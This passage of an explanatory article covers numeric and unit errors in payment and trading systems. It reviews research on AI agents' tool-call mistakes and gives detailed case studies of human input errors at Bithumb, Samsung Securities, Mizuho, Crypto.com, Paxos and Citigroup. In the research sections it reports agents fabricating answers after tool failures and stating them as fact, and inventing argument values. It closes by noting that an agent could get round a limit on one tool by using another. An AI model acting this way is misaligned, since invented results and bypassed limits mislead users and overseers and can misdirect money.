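One study tested seven models on 15,456 tasks with deliberate disturbances, such as vague requests, confusing tool names, misleading results and timeouts. Models struggled most when the disturbance was in a tool's output, which might, for example, contain several candidate values or lack part of the evidence. Each test covered a single tool call, so the results don't show how often a misread result leads to a wrong amount in a later call. They do suggest that developers should pay as much attention to tools' outputs as to their inputs.

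### Stale figures

Lobstar Wilde's balance was up to date, and the agent misunderstood only what it meant. A figure can also be correct when an agent reads it but wrong by the time it is used. Suppose an agent notes that a customer is owed $45, and an employee then gives the customer a $20 credit. The agent should now refund $25. If it sends 4500, the original amount in cents, the payment processor will accept the call as long as at least that much of the original charge has not already been refunded.

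How long a figure stays usable depends on what it describes. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people judged whether an assistant should answer from data it already had or call the tool again. According to their instructions, stock prices may need refreshing every few seconds or minutes, while the list of United Nations members might last a year. A developer could turn such judgements into an expiry time for each kind of figure. When a balance is about to determine a payment, it is safest for the agent to fetch it again.

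Telling the agent that something has changed may not be enough. *STALE* (2026) tested long-term memory in assistants with 400 scenarios in which newer information implicitly contradicted older information. Models could recognise that a memory was out of date and still fail to act on the new fact. Questions worded as if the old fact were still true also misled them easily. So a customer who writes "please send the $45 you owe me" may well get $45, even if the agent has a record of the credit.

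### Right amount, wrong place

Human traders make field errors too. In a closely related error, the amount is right but the customer is wrong. The refund tool identifies the charge by a code, and a code copied from another customer's record is just as valid as the right one.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured how often agents choose the right tool but the wrong target. It tested five models on 60 tasks written for the study, involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with methods that went straight to the action, they acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs.

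These rates are high partly because the tasks deliberately included colleagues with the same name and documents with similar titles. Any action on a truly ambiguous request also counted as an error, and none of the tasks was a payment. But customer databases are full of near-duplicates too, and a limit on the size of refunds won't stop a correct $45 from going to the wrong account.

The researchers then added a gate that allowed a call only after the agent had linked each name to a specific record. Wrong-target actions disappeared in this test, but the agents finished fewer tasks because they stopped to ask whenever more than one record matched.

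### Invented values

Sometimes the agent doesn't have the correct number at all. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) links invented tool-call arguments to unclear or incomplete plans. An agent that hasn't worked out where a value should come from may leave it out or make one up, and assume the call is valid either way.

The most detailed recent figures come from medical research software. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, gave nine language models access to 157 tools for tasks such as analysing scans and searching drug databases. They ran each model both with and without reasoning. Depending on the model and setting, 5.5% to 19.7% of calls contained at least one value that came from neither the user nor the tool's schema.

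Most of these were settings the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths and options for training a model. Some may have been harmless, but the count is also too low, because a value was treated as genuine if it appeared anywhere in the request, even when it belonged to something else.

Another 174 requests left out a value that the tool required. The models invented the missing value in 62.1% of these cases in the worst setting, and in 27.6% in the setting that was most accurate on ordinary requests. At best, they handled 5.7% correctly. They often made no call, which doesn't help the user but does no direct damage. All nine models were open and small enough to run on one graphics card, so the strongest commercial models may well do better.

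Tzanis and Klontzas's own agents can't invent a value, because the model can only pick from a list or choose "not specified". Ordinary code builds the list by collecting all the values from the request and the schema that might fit an argument. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. This worked in 86.2% to 93.7% of the incomplete requests.

The method doesn't prevent field errors. In two to six cases per agent, the model replaced a missing value with another value from the request. A customer who writes about order 88213 without naming an amount could still receive $882.13.

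Agents also invent results when a tool fails, and a made-up result can become the next call's argument. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) caused tool faults in 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate of invented answers reached 38%, but when a tool refused outright, the agent usually reported that it had failed. A tool that can't read the full balance should therefore return an error instead of a partial one.

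### After a wrong value goes in

Agents seldom notice a wrong argument once the call has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first call in each run and replaced one argument with a wrong one that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. Of 1,085 such runs, 74.5% had wrong outcomes, compared with 52.4% of normal runs of the same tasks. Among runs in which every call went through without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

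The swap turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones. In 157 of those cases, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, although the result it received was for the wrong city, date or patient. The seven models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompt didn't show them the tools' schemas. Newer models probably notice more of these errors. Still, an agent can catch a weather report for the wrong city because the report names the city, while a refund of the wrong amount may return only a confirmation.

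A second model checking the work may also miss the error. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs of runs, the error rate seemed to rise by only 2.5 points. The panel had a description of each task but not the correct values, so it had little to compare the answers with.

Gurram also tried a simple rule that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers. In a comparison run without the rule, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, against 56% of all tasks, so most of the withheld answers were probably right. The rule withheld them partly because it counted list numbers and parts of dates as invented figures. The scoring was crude, and a better version might work well against invented amounts, but it would still have allowed Lobstar Wilde's 52 million, because that number came from the wallet.

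## Input errors in trading and payments, by type

People were mistyping amounts long before AI agents began moving money a few years ago, and courts and regulators have examined some of the results in detail. The six cases below involve the same kinds of error that agents make. For the first three, the last column compares market values.

| Case | Error | Intended | Went through | Times too large |
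|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bithumb, 2026 | Unit | 620,000 won | 620,000 bitcoin | about 98 million |
| Samsung Securities, 2018 | Unit | 1,000 won per share held | 1,000 shares per share held | about 40,000 |
| Mizuho Securities, 2005 | Field | 1 share at 610,000 yen | 610,000 shares at 1 yen | 610,000 |
| Crypto.com, 2021 | Field | 100 Australian dollars | 10,474,143 Australian dollars | about 105,000 |
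| Paxos, 2025 | Scale | 300 million tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1 million |
| Citigroup, 2024 | Probably scale | $280 | $81 trillion | about 289 billion |

A schema that asked for a positive whole number would have accepted every one of these.

### Won and bitcoin at Bithumb

On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, entered the prizes for a promotion in bitcoin instead of won. Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* puts the intended prizes at 2,000 to 50,000 won (roughly $1.40 to $34). Each winner received at least 2,000 bitcoin, and one bitcoin then cost about 98 million won. Kim's *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion* puts the total given away at about 620,000 bitcoin instead of 620,000 won ($426).

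Reports differ on how many people were paid. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, gives 249, while Financial News (2026) reports that 695 participants got 2,000 bitcoin each. The second account can't be right, since the payments would total 1.39 million bitcoin. Perhaps 695 people took part and 249 won something.

The number was correct, so a limit on the number alone would have helped only if Bithumb had set a separate one for each currency. Comparing the payout with the exchange's holdings should have caught the error, because Bithumb owned only about 42,000 bitcoin and was giving away 15 times as many. Bithumb had a policy of making that comparison, but its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the check had failed and that the recorded balance lagged behind transactions by about 24 hours. Bithumb also hadn't put the prize money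 in a separate account. A separate account would have limited the damage to its balance. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* adds that nobody had to give a second approval.

This kind of check can fail if the balance is old, even when the comparison runs properly. If the software compares each prize of 2,000 bitcoin with the same day-old balance of 42,000, all 249 pass, although the exchange runs out of bitcoin after the first 21. Kim's report isn't detailed enough to show whether this happened. But Financial News (2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked at the hearing whether Bithumb could have credited as many as 10 million bitcoin, the chief executive answered, "In theory, yes." That suggests there was no working limit on the total.

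Bithumb could hand out bitcoin it didn't have because the credits were entries in its own books. Within minutes, before the exchange froze their accounts, customers sold 1,786 of the credited bitcoin, or 0.3% of the payout, and the price fell by 17%. Bithumb recovered most of the rest and paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation to users hurt by the price swings.

South Korea's Financial Services Commission ordered inspections two days later (*FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026). Its *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that the inspections found three of the country's five main exchanges compared their books with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours, and most had weak controls on manually entered payouts. The commission now requires a comparison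 every five minutes, a third-party cross-check, extra approvals that depend on the amount, and software that blocks any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

A comparison every five minutes might still have come too late to prevent the sales. Comparing the payout with a plan is more promising because it happens before anyone is paid, and it is one of the few checks here that test the unit directly. It depends on someone recording the plan separately, because if the employee who types the payout also copies "bitcoin" into the plan, the two will match and the check will miss the error.

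### Won and shares at Samsung Securities

Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, had made nearly the same mistake eight years earlier. On 6 April 2018, it was due to pay a dividend of 1,000 won per share to 2,018 employees who held its stock. An employee entered "shares" instead of "won", and the firm credited 1,000 new shares for each share held.

Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months* gives the total as 2,812,950,000 shares. The employees must therefore have held 2,812,950 shares between them, and the correct dividend was 2,812,950,000 won. The number was right but the unit was wrong, as at Bithumb. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Ordered to Compensate for "Ghost Stock" Dividend Error* values the shares at 112 trillion won, or nearly 40,000 won each.

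None of these shares existed, but employees could sell them anyway. At least 16 did, according to Aju Business Daily, and the share price fell by as much as 11.7% during the day. The Financial Services Commission's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) says that after recognising the error, the firm took 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares and almost an hour to remove them from accounts.

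The regulator found that brokers confirmed their total balance of each stock every day but didn't check whether it equalled the sum of their customers' holdings. It also found no cap on the number of shares that staff could add to accounts by hand. It proposed one, with 5% of a company's shares or 6 billion won as examples, either of which would have stopped the dividend.

It also told brokers to use separate systems for cash and stock dividends, and to pay the cash through banks. This is more thorough than a cap, because an employee can't enter the wrong unit in a system that pays only won. Similarly, a developer can give an agent a refund tool that pays in a single currency and has no currency argument.

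The Korea Times (2018) reports that the regulator banned Samsung Securities from taking new clients for six months, suspended its chief executive for three months and fined it 144 million won, or about $129,000. Lawsuits cost the firm more than the fine. In one, the Supreme Court ordered it to pay the national pension fund about 1.86 billion won, half of the fund's assessed losses, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

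South Korea's 2018 measures were a good remedy for the mistake Bithumb made, but they applied only to securities firms. After the Bithumb payout, the head of the country's financial inspectorate said that cryptocurrency exchanges should face the same oversight as banks and other financial firms, but that existing law didn't allow it.

### Price and quantity at Mizuho Securities

On 8 December 2005, shares in J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An employee of the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen, but offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares. The best account is the Tokyo High Court's 2013 judgment. Sumida translated it into German, with a commentary, in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

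Mizuho's terminal showed the warning "beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to dismiss it. The court found that Mizuho had no cap on the number of shares in an order and didn't require a second person to check orders that triggered a warning.

A cap on the order's notional value might not have helped, because the intended order (1 share at 610,000 yen) and the mistaken one (610,000 shares at 1 yen) had the same notional value. To tell them apart by value, the software must use a price from outside the order. Buyers were bidding 672,000 yen for J-Com at the time, and at that price the mistaken order was worth about 410 billion yen.

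The exchange didn't reject the price of 1 yen either. In a statement after the incident, the Tokyo Stock Exchange explained that each share has a daily price range and that it treats an order outside the range as if it were at the nearest limit, a practice it called "deemed processing". J-Com had no range yet, because the exchange bases a new share's range on its first trading price. Mizuho's order produced that first trade, at 672,000 yen, which set the range at 100,000 yen on either side. The exchange then registered the unsold shares at the lower limit of 572,000 yen.

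This rule kept Mizuho from selling at 1 yen, but it replaced an absurd price with a reasonable one and left the order active. Rejecting the order would have stopped the error. A software tool that quietly changes an out-of-range argument to the nearest permitted value has the same drawback.

The repricing also caused the cancellation to fail, because the exchange's system had a fault that affected attempts to cancel a repriced order while it was still being matched with buyers. Mizuho first tried to cancel 85 seconds after placing the order. The system returned a message that the order was already complete, with 1,822 shares sold, although most of it was still on offer. Five more attempts to cancel it and three to change it also failed. The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for leaving the new price out of its cancellation, then withdrew that explanation and apologised.

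The court's findings allow a fairly exact timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | Mizuho's order reaches the market |
| about 9:28 | Staff at the exchange and at Mizuho both notice something wrong |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho first tries to cancel |
| 9:31:29 | Sales reach 14,696 shares, more than J-Com has issued |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach 43,535 shares |
| 9:35:43 | Mizuho starts buying shares to offset its own order |
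| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes buying |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones to say it has decided to halt trading |

People at Mizuho and the exchange noticed the problem almost immediately, yet the order stayed open for more than nine minutes. Under the exchange's guideline, staff had to check any order above 5,000 shares as a possible mistake, but they didn't have to stop it. They assumed that Mizuho would cancel the order itself, and some doubted that a halt was fair to other traders. Mizuho lost nearly 40 billion yen. An order limit did apply when Mizuho tried to buy the shares back. It capped the first purchase at 500 shares, and Mizuho had to buy the rest through the exchange's own terminal.

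Mizuho sued the exchange for 41.5 billion yen. The court found the exchange grossly negligent for failing to halt trading by 9:35, but not for the software fault, which had caused no trouble in more than five years. It awarded Mizuho 10.7 billion yen after deducting 30% for Mizuho's own mistakes. The judgment became final in 2015, when the Supreme Court dismissed both sides' appeals, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Conclusion Of Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

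Both missing caps now exist. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Order Management Guidelines* (2018) says that since 2006 brokers have had to set limits that block orders above a certain quantity or value. The exchange also rejects any order for more than 30% of a company's listed shares, according to its parent company, JPX. For J-Com, that limit would have been 4,350 shares. These caps catch a swapped price and quantity only if the swap makes the quantity unusually large. An order for 600 shares at 500 yen, entered as 500 shares at 600 yen, would pass both.

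### An account number at Crypto.com

In May 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com had to refund a deposit of 100 Australian dollars because the names on the customer's accounts didn't match. Ton reports in *Lack of understanding behind $10m crypto cash splash* that a staff member typed a bank account number into the box for the amount. The customer's partner, who owned the account, received 10,474,143 dollars.

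Comparing the refund with the original deposit, as Stripe does, would have caught this. Crypto.com should have known the deposit amount. But *Crypto.com Sent User $6.6M Due to Excel Bungle, Court Hears*, from Blockworks, reports that a compliance officer told a court the refund process was manual and relied on Excel records. An Australian payment provider then picked up the request and made the transfer. If the provider saw only the refund request, it couldn't compare the amount with the deposit, but it could still have questioned a refund of 10 million dollars.

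Crypto.com also took seven months to notice. Business Insider's *Cryptocurrency firm accidentally sent $10.5 million rather than $100 to Australian woman* says an audit found the error in late December. By then the couple had bought property and sent several million dollars abroad. The customer and his former partner later went to prison for theft. Crypto.com has declined to say how much it recovered.

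The 2022 civil ruling was a default judgment, according to the Victorian Reports entry for *Foris GFS Aust PL v Manivel* (2025), meaning that no defendant appeared in court to dispute the company's account of the mistake. The judge in the later criminal case described the mistake the same way, so there is little reason to doubt that account.

One type of input error is entering a number in the wrong field. In May 2022, a Citigroup employee entered an order's value as its quantity. An agent that enters an order number as a refund amount makes the same mistake.

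### Six extra zeros at Paxos

Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a token meant to be worth exactly one dollar. On 15 October 2025, Paxos mistakenly created 300 trillion tokens, far more than the number of dollars that exist. DL News worked out the intended number, 300 million, from the public blockchain transactions around the error (*Paxos' $300tn stablecoin blunder sparks confusion amid firm's trust charter bid*). A Paxos wallet destroyed 300 million tokens, created 300 trillion, destroyed those and then created 300 million.

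Falk, in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* (the title is itself wrong by a factor of a hundred), points out that the error was a factor of exactly one million and that PYUSD has six decimals. One token is therefore a million base units. The likely explanation is that an employee converted the amount to base units and the software then converted it again:

300 million tokens × 10<sup>6</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> base units (correct)

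3 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> base units = 300 trillion tokens

If Falk is right, the scale error began as a misunderstanding about units, similar to the mistake an agent makes when it sends cents to a tool that expects dollars. Paxos has said only that it was an "internal technical error". DL News mentions a similar case from 2019, when the stablecoin company Tether created $5 billion of its token instead of $50 million. Its technology chief blamed an issue with token decimals.

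Paxos could have limited how many tokens one transaction can create, either in its own software or in the blockchain program that controls the token. Falk also suggests requiring several people to sign for large amounts, and warning anyone who tries to create more tokens than there are dollars in circulation. That last threshold is much too high, because the four other addresses that had ever created PYUSD had made about 6.4 billion tokens between them. A limit of 10 billion would have left plenty of room for normal business and stopped this transaction, which was 30,000 times that size.

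No customer lost money. The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, and the company destroyed them after about 22 minutes. DL News quotes a security specialist who thought this was slow for a company that claimed to have spotted the problem immediately. The delay did no harm because Paxos could undo its own action. If it had sent the tokens to a customer, the customer could have sold some of them in those 22 minutes.

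### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion, more than twice the annual GDP of the United States, instead of $280. According to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025), the $280 was the total of four payments bound for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A screen for possible sanctions violations had stopped the payments in mid-March. Citigroup soon cleared them, but an employee later entered the transaction through a back-up system with a cumbersome interface and made an input error.

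The $81 trillion error was probably one of scale, though the evidence doesn't allow a firmer classification. Extra zeros are the obvious explanation, but adding them to $280 can't produce a number that begins with 81. Twelve extra zeros would give the published figure if one of the four payments was for about $81, but that is a guess.

Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after it had gone through, according to Fortune (2025). Citigroup reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly deposited $81 trillion into a client's account, instead of $280*, the bank credited its "detective controls", which find errors after they happen. Those controls worked, but the case shows that the system would accept practically any amount. A limit of a trillion dollars would have stopped the entry without blocking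 legitimate payments. Relying on human approval alone is also risky, even for an error this large, since two employees missed it.

### Errors missing from the record

These cases are well known because the errors got through. When a check rejects an order, the person who made the mistake usually corrects it and nobody writes about it. The cases therefore can't show how often people enter wrong numbers or how many the existing checks stop.

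The few published counts aren't much help. The Reuters report cites an internal Citigroup document, seen by the Financial Times, that lists 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Nobody can calculate a rate from these figures without the number of payments, and the drop could easily be chance. Lee reports 57 hacking and system incidents at the five South Korean exchanges between 2020 and April 2026, of which Upbit reported 26 and Bithumb 14. But each exchange decides what to count. Gopax includes faults that stopped users from seeing their balances. Bithumb counts a system failure only when all users have trouble reaching core services for at least ten minutes, a definition that, read literally, would exclude its bitcoin payout.

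The type of business also affects which errors become public. Anyone could see the Paxos error on the blockchain, although it harmed nobody. Citigroup's error took about ten months to reach the press. An error of the same size at a bank with more discreet employees might never have become public, so the four crypto cases mentioned here don't establish that crypto companies are especially careless.

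The Investor reports that the South Korean broker Hanmaek lost about 46.2 billion won in 2013 after an input error in its automated options trading and went bankrupt. The report doesn't specify the wrong input, so the error is hard to classify. Knight Capital's large loss in 2012 came from faulty software, so it doesn't count as an input error here.

The most serious gap in the table is probably the lack of small errors. The smallest ratio is about 40,000, so even a very loose limit would have caught every error listed. Crypto.com took seven months to notice a refund that was about 105,000 times too large. If the employee had typed 200 dollars instead of 100, the company might never have noticed. A limit tight enough to catch an error that small would also reject some correct entries, but the famous cases are all errors, so they can't be used to estimate how many.

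## The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022, control by control

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares on European stock markets created an order for $444 billion, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. Accounts of input errors seldom list the checks that an order passed, but two UK regulators did so for this one and reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute. Their accounts are the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the central bank that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

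### One number, two fields

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell some of the underlying shares, starting with $58 million of European ones.

It was a public holiday in Britain, and a spreadsheet tool that the desk sometimes used for this job was unavailable, so the trader built the order directly in PTE, the desk's order-entry system. PTE could turn an index into a basket, a group of share orders sent together. It had two fields for the basket's size, one for a notional value in dollars and one for a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field.

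One unit of the index cost $7,684.40, so the choice of field made an enormous difference.

| Field | Meaning of 58,000,000 | Units | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional value (intended) | dollars | about 7,548 | $58 million |
| Quantity (used) | index units | 58 million | about $446 billion |

Both regulators put the basket at $444 billion. The small gap may come from slightly different share prices, since PTE split the basket into 349 orders, one for each stock. The average order should have been about $166,000 but was nearly $1.3 billion.

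### A missing price that looked like confirmation

The trader did check the size. One field on the PTE screen displayed the basket's value, which the software calculated by multiplying the quantity by a benchmark price. That morning the benchmark was the previous day's closing price, and PTE needed an outside data feed to get it. The feed was down, and PTE used −1 as the price:

58,000,000 × −1 = −58,000,000

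The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". The minus sign may not have looked odd because the order was a sale. The field would have shown about $444 billion if the feed had been working.

Programmers often use −1 to mark a missing value, which is dangerous if other code treats it as a number. Here it made the check repeat the trader's own entry with a minus sign in front. Almost any other result would have been safer. A default of 0 would have produced a value of zero, and a blank field would at least have looked like a fault. A system designed to fail closed would have refused the order until it had a price.

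Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader looked only at this one.

### 711 warnings and one button

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with hard and soft blocks together. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens. The trader had two options, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and PTE didn't require the trader to scroll down before choosing. The trader chose the override without reading the rest, and PTE cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block.

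The only check on the basket's total value was a soft block at $100 million. The basket was about 4,440 times that limit and triggered the warning, but the missing market data affected this check too. The warning read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, this line was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled down to it would have learned that a figure was missing, but not that the basket was thousands of times the limit.

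PTE then displayed a final confirmation with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total was correct, but the trader still clicked "OK", so the missing price can't explain the whole failure. The trader had just seen a reassuring number and dismissed a long list of warnings, and may have treated the last screen as a formality.

In November 2020, a trader on this desk closed a correct PTE warning that some orders would go out with price limits attached. The trader later explained that traders often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and limit prices. An internal audit that year found that nobody at Citigroup was monitoring whether overrides of PTE's soft blocks in the region were appropriate.

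The disciplinary committee of the Helsinki stock exchange gave little weight to the argument that one person had made a slip. According to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, the committee found that the mistake was "quite easily recurring", so the controls could reasonably be expected to stop it.

### What each control stopped

The orders went from PTE to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The trader had chosen a method that splits each order into small pieces and sells them through the day, roughly in line with the usual trading volume. The table shows the value of the orders at each step through both systems.

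| Control | Threshold | Effect | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket value, soft block | $100 million | Trader overrode it | $444 billion |
| Value per stock, soft block | $50 million | Trader overrode it | $444 billion |
| Share of a stock's average daily volume, soft block | 30% | Trader overrode it | $444 billion |
| Value or quantity per stock, hard blocks | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion | $196 billion |
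| Final confirmation | None | Trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart's entry checks | Missing data or closed market | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Large-order alert | $25 million per order | Sent 284 alerts, stopped nothing | $189 billion |
| Price move since the order arrived | 15% | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion | About $187 billion |
| Three other automatic suspensions | Not published | Suspended 234 orders worth about $161 billion | $24.6 billion |
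| Trader's cancellation at 09:10:30 | None | Stopped everything unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

Some published figures look inconsistent because they measure different things. In its press release, the FCA credits Citigroup's controls with blocking $255 billion, the sum of the $248 billion that PTE stopped and the $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected. The $7 billion was mostly luck, since those orders failed because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size.

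The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block warnings, while the FCA counts 58 blocked orders. An order that broke both the value limit and the quantity limit would produce two warnings, so seven such orders would explain the difference.

The last rows of the table are harder to reconcile. Subtracting the $163 billion of suspended orders from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, but the FCA gives $24.6 billion for the 42 orders still active. The difference matches the $1.4 billion sold, so the lower figure may leave out shares already sold, but rounding could also explain it. The sales did not all come from those 42 orders, because CitiSmart had begun to process the other 242 before suspending them. By the end, 283 of the 284 orders had resulted in some sales.

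The most effective control after PTE was probably a limit on message rates, which had nothing to do with money. CitiSmart suspends an order that generates messages too quickly, and the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 234 alerts for these suspensions. Subtracting the 8 price suspensions from 242 leaves the same number. The notices mention four controls and don't give the full split, but the message limit seems to have held back most of the $163 billion.

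The slow selling method also helped. In just under 14 minutes, CitiSmart sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted, an average of about $100 million a minute.

### Fourteen minutes in the market

Two Citigroup teams should have noticed the problem. The first was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk received the 284 large-order alerts, all visibly linked to one trader, and passed none on. When prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop, phoned other desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

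The second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while using a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal correctly. The system should have shown Citigroup holding a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes.

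By then, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4%. The main Swedish index fell by about 8% before prices recovered, and Fortune (2022) puts the temporary loss across European markets at €300 billion. BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that turnover on the Nordic exchanges was about five times normal during those minutes. The Stockholm exchange could automatically halt trading in individual stocks, but each stock had its own threshold.

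Staff at the Nordic exchanges identified Citigroup as the largest seller and tried to phone its head of trading, but the person registered with them no longer held that job. About four hours after the fall, Citigroup applied to have trades cancelled. The Stockholm exchange had already said it saw no reason to cancel any, because its own systems had worked normally.

### Controls that could have changed the outcome

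The most obvious missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and on the day of the error its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concludes that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket, which was 111 times that limit.

This is very likely right, but the soft block on the basket's value produced no figure because market data were missing, and a hard block that used the same data might have failed in the same way. The regulators don't explain which price the hard block would have used. PTE evidently had usable prices somewhere, because it applied the $2 billion limit to individual stocks and displayed the correct total on the final screen.

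A $4 billion limit is also loose for a desk that wanted to sell $58 million. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the limit stops this field error only if the trader types more than about 520,000. A trader who wanted $500,000 of shares but used the wrong field would create a $3.8 billion basket, which the hard block would let through.

A limit based on trading volume would have been more robust, because it compares one number of shares with another and doesn't need a price. Citigroup blocked any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume if the order went straight to an exchange, but not if it went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this hard block would have stopped every order in the basket. PTE was already comparing orders with average daily volume that morning, and its soft limit of 30% produced many of the 711 warnings, so Citigroup only had to apply the hard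 block to these orders too.

The limit on price moves would have helped less, because it acts only after the price has moved and so can't prevent an error of this kind. CitiSmart suspended an order once the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup set the limit at 5% in 2015, raised it to 15% in March 2020 when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it again until after the error. At 15%, it suspended only 8 orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority believes a 5% limit would have made the sales significantly smaller, but neither regulator estimates by how much.

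A lower limit per stock, which the FCA also recommends, is not enough without a limit on the basket's total. Citigroup later cut its limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. If all 291 orders that left PTE had been just under the new limit, they would still have added up to $73 billion, more than a thousand times the intended sale.

### The cost and the repairs

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the fines totalled more than that. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million for weaknesses over a four-year period that included this incident, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Bank of England gives the combined penalty as £61.6 million, after a 30% discount on both fines for settling early. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined a German Citigroup subsidiary almost €13 million for lacking suitable limits and failing to prevent erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global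 Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The Helsinki exchange imposed a fine of €350,000, and the Stockholm exchange imposed one of 6 million Swedish kronor.

Citigroup changed the main limits within eleven days.

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | New setting | Date changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of a basket, hard block | None in London | $4 billion | 13 May |
| Value per stock, hard block | $2 billion | $250 million | 5 May |
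| Share of average daily volume, hard block | None for orders sent to CitiSmart | 95% | 13 May |
| Price move before suspension | 15% | 5% | 5 or 6 May |

The speed of these first repairs suggests that the missing limits were neither technically difficult nor very expensive to add. Citigroup argued in Helsinki that improving its controls afterwards didn't prove the old ones had been inadequate. The disciplinary committee accepted the point but thought the changes showed clear room for improvement. The FCA had sharply criticised the design of the pop-up, but it lists no redesign among the first repairs.

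### Faults that do not need a human typist

An AI agent that called PTE as a tool could have failed in the same way without a typing error. Suppose it enters 58,000,000 in the quantity field, reads back a value of −58,000,000 and compares this with the $58 million it was told to sell. The figures appear to match, and repeating the check won't reveal the error, because a readback is useful only if it contains information that the original entry did not.

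The mistake was easy to make because PTE had two size fields and the same number was valid in both. A tool could require both the value and the quantity, and refuse the call unless the value equals the quantity multiplied by a current price. A wrong order size would then pass this check only if the agent made two consistent errors.

PTE also checked each of the basket's 349 orders separately. It removed the 58 that broke a hard limit and let the other 291 continue. But 58 such orders in one basket are strong evidence that the rest are wrong too. Even if the remaining orders had been the right size, together they would no longer have matched the index that the trader wanted to sell. An agent that submits a batch of payments could cause similar damage if the payment system rejects the largest ones and pays the others. Rejecting the whole batch is usually safer when the items come from one calculation.

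Citigroup's limits also depended on the route. New York had a block that London lacked, and a volume limit applied to orders sent straight to an exchange but not to those sent through an algorithm. Similarly, an agent with two tools that reach the same bank account could bypass a limit on one by using the other, even without intending to.

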